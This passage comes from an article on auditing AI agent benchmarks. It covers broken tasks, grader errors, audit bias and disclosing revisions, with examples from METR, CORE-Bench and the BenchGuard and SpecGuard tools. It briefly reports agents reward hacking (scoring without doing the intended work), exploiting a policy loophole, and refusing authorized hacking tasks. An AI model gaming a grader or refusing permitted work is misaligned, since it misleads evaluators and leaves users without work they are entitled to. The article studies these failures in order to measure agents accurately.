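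But the airline is also a user. It wrote the policy and may not want agents to exploit gaps in it. If the airline accepts the solution, the benchmark should too. Otherwise, someone should close the loophole in the policy, and an agent that still made the booking after that would be faulty. Either way, the original failure isn't evidence that the agent couldn't handle the request.

### Is a task that no agent passes usually broken?

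Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is most likely broken. This rule is useful for deciding which tasks to inspect, but how often it is right depends on how hard the valid tasks are.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 100 of which are broken and impossible to pass, and a team treats every task that no agent has passed as broken. If 2% of the 900 sound tasks also have no passes, the rule flags 18 sound tasks along with the 100 broken ones, so about 85% of the flagged tasks are broken. If 40% of the sound tasks have no passes, the rule flags 360 sound tasks, and only about 22% of the flagged tasks are broken.

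Real benchmarks include failures caused by faulty evaluations and failures caused by faulty agents. Most of the hard SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited were flawed, but most of the early failures on the Remote Labor Index were probably the agents' fault, since freelancers had completed every project.

Huang and colleagues reran the reference solutions for nine tasks that every tested agent had failed, and all nine passed. This shows little more than that the nine tasks still worked. It is weak evidence against the rule because their system admits a task only if its reference solution passes, so it had already removed the tasks that would have supported the rule.

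A task can be unfair even if its reference solution passes. When Huang and colleagues checked 20 randomly chosen tasks by hand, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. Some graders required exact spacing or a particular order of fields that the instructions didn't specify. A reference solution written to match the grader passes such a task even though a competent agent may fail it every time.

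After 100 failures in a row on a task, the agent's true success rate is very likely below 3%, but after three failures it could still be above 60%. A team should therefore start with the tasks that have many attempts and no passes, and check whether someone can solve them from the instructions alone. It shouldn't delete these tasks before checking, because they may be the only ones that distinguish the next agent from the current one.

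### Reviewers can blame the test too often

Suppose a team reviews 100 failures, 15 of which the test caused. The reviewer recognizes 80% of those 15 but also wrongly blames the test for 10% of the real product faults.

| | Reviewer blames the test | Reviewer blames the product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at fault | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Product at fault | 8.5 | 76.5 | 85 |
| Total | 20.5 | 79.5 | 100 |

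The test is at fault in 12 of the 20.5 flagged failures, or about 59%. If the team counted all the flagged failures as passes, it would overlook eight or nine real product faults.

Requiring two reviewers to agree makes their flags more reliable. If both have these error rates and make mistakes independently, both would flag about 9.6 of the test's faults and 0.85 of the product's, so 92% of their shared flags would be right. But this rule would miss more than a third of the test's faults. Real reviewers also often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

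The same reviewer's flags are more often right when tests cause more of the failures. If the test caused 50 of the 100 failures, about 89% of the flags would be right. This is closer to what happens when a strong agent runs on an old benchmark, as with CORE-Bench. A team with a weak agent and a well-maintained test should require stronger evidence before blaming the test, especially if the reviewers built the agent and want it to pass.

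### Why auditing only failures inflates the score

Teams naturally investigate failed runs, but correcting only those grades can make an accurate score wrong. Suppose a grader passes 60 of 100 runs and fails 40, and six grades in each group are wrong. The agent succeeded in 54 of the passed runs and six of the failed ones, so the true total is 60 and the reported score is right. A team that audits only the failures will find the six wrongly failed runs and raise the score to 66.

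Auditing a random sample of both passes and failures avoids this. In a sample of 20 passes and 20 failures, the team would expect to find two wrong passes (10%) and three wrong failures (15%). The corrected score is then 60 − 0.10 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 60. With samples this small, the correction is very uncertain, but it isn't biased upward.

CORE-Bench has a similar problem. Its developers describe regrading answers that the grader had rejected, but don't mention checking the 35 it had passed. They also recommend manual checks for the "last mile" of unsolved tasks, which could only raise scores. On the CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard, only Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has a manually validated score. Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold has an automatic score of 62%, which is 16 points below Opus 4.5's automatic score and 33 points below its validated score. The 33-point gap isn't a fair comparison, because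 nobody has published a regraded score for Sonnet.

METR checks its evaluations for both undeserved successes and unfair failures. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs each task six times and looks for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a good score without doing the intended work. Models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers check them before METR changes any scores. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens (units of text), since too few could cause unfair failures. The process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software or the tasks often need repairs.

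A team should also decide what counts as a grading error before it sees the results. Otherwise it may accept a rounded answer from its own agent and reject one from a competitor. METR chooses its scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs the main set of tasks. Reviewers will still find cases that their criteria don't cover. When they add a rule, they should apply it to every agent's runs, including those they have already reviewed.

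### What automated checks can find

Analyzing transcripts in bulk can show which failures are unrelated to ability. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 transcripts of agents, built on nine models, attempting 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy violation detector in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and two called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were told to call one every turn.

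How to classify these failures depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A refusal doesn't show that a model lacks hacking skills, so it would make a capability test misleading. For a security company that wants the agent for authorized testing, the same refusal is a product fault. The institute's summary gives no error rate for the analysis, so a team that copies the method should check a sample of the labels against its own reading.

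Other tools look for defects in the test before anyone runs an agent. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which uses a language model to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, grading code and environment. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific tasks, it helped find 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one, the instructions asked for drugs in a standard chemical notation, but the grader searched for a drug's ordinary name.

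The biology benchmark BIXBench provides a more independent test, because experts had already revised 17 of its 50 tasks for other reasons. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly (54%), and five models together identified 20 (83%), for less than $15 in total.

Someone then has to review the models' output. The five models produced 383 findings for the 50 tasks, including duplicates. Depending on the model, only 23% to 47% of findings on the revised tasks exactly matched an issue the experts had fixed. Some of the other findings were also real issues. All five models reported that one reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned, an issue the experts had not flagged. Tu and colleagues sorted all 272 unmatched findings in less than an hour and found five more tasks with likely inconsistencies.

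In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) look for a narrower fault, where the tests contradict the task's description. One model turns the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests. The proof checker Lean then verifies whether any program could satisfy both. They tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests they had changed to contradict the description. SpecGuard detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts, depending on the model, and produced a formal proof for up to 51.1%.

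The table compares SpecGuard with an ordinary judge that read the task and the tests. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflicts missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unchanged tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard missed far fewer conflicts than the judge because it declined to decide in about a third of cases, but the judge detected slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks had such a conflict, about a third of SpecGuard's alarms would be right, compared with 58% of the judge's. Some of the alarms counted as false may be real conflicts, since the original benchmark has flawed tasks too.

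A proof is easier to check than a judge's opinion, but it applies only to the translated task. Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 proofs and found that 52 represented the original task faithfully. They also collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts from software projects. SpecGuard flagged nine, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve. At present, SpecGuard is better suited to choosing which tests a person should read than to approving a whole benchmark.

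### What to change, re-run and disclose

| Answer | Change | Re-run | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product fault | The agent, and add the failure to the regression suite | The new version on the whole suite | The original score, and the new one as a new version |
| Grader fault | The grader | The new grader on every agent's stored runs, passes included | Both scores, and how many verdicts changed in each direction |
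| Broken task or environment | Repair the task or remove it for everyone | Every agent on the repaired tasks | Which tasks changed, and scores on the tasks that all agents attempted |
| Unclear or wrong specification | Whoever owns the requirement decides, then the team updates the instructions and grader | Every agent if the instructions changed; otherwise regrade stored runs | The decision, and a range until someone makes it |

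If an agent passes 70 of 100 runs, fails 25, and the other five depend on an undecided policy, its success rate is between 70% and 75%.

Regrading stored runs is enough only when the agent's task stays the same. Instructing agents to beat the target in METR's threshold tasks, for example, would require new runs, because agents that stopped at the target might have continued if asked.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is a good example of how to disclose a large revision. METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because they had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors. It also added 73 tasks. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models and published the old and new figures side by side. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The other 19 models have only old estimates, which aren't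 directly comparable with the new ones.

Because METR repaired old tasks and added new ones at the same time, its figures don't show how much the repairs alone mattered. It did test the effect of switching evaluation software separately, by running five models on the old tasks in both the old and new systems. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the old system. METR also keeps a dated public list of updates to its estimates. In March 2026 it used the list to report correcting a mistake in its statistical analysis, so anyone who had quoted an earlier figure could find out that it had changed.
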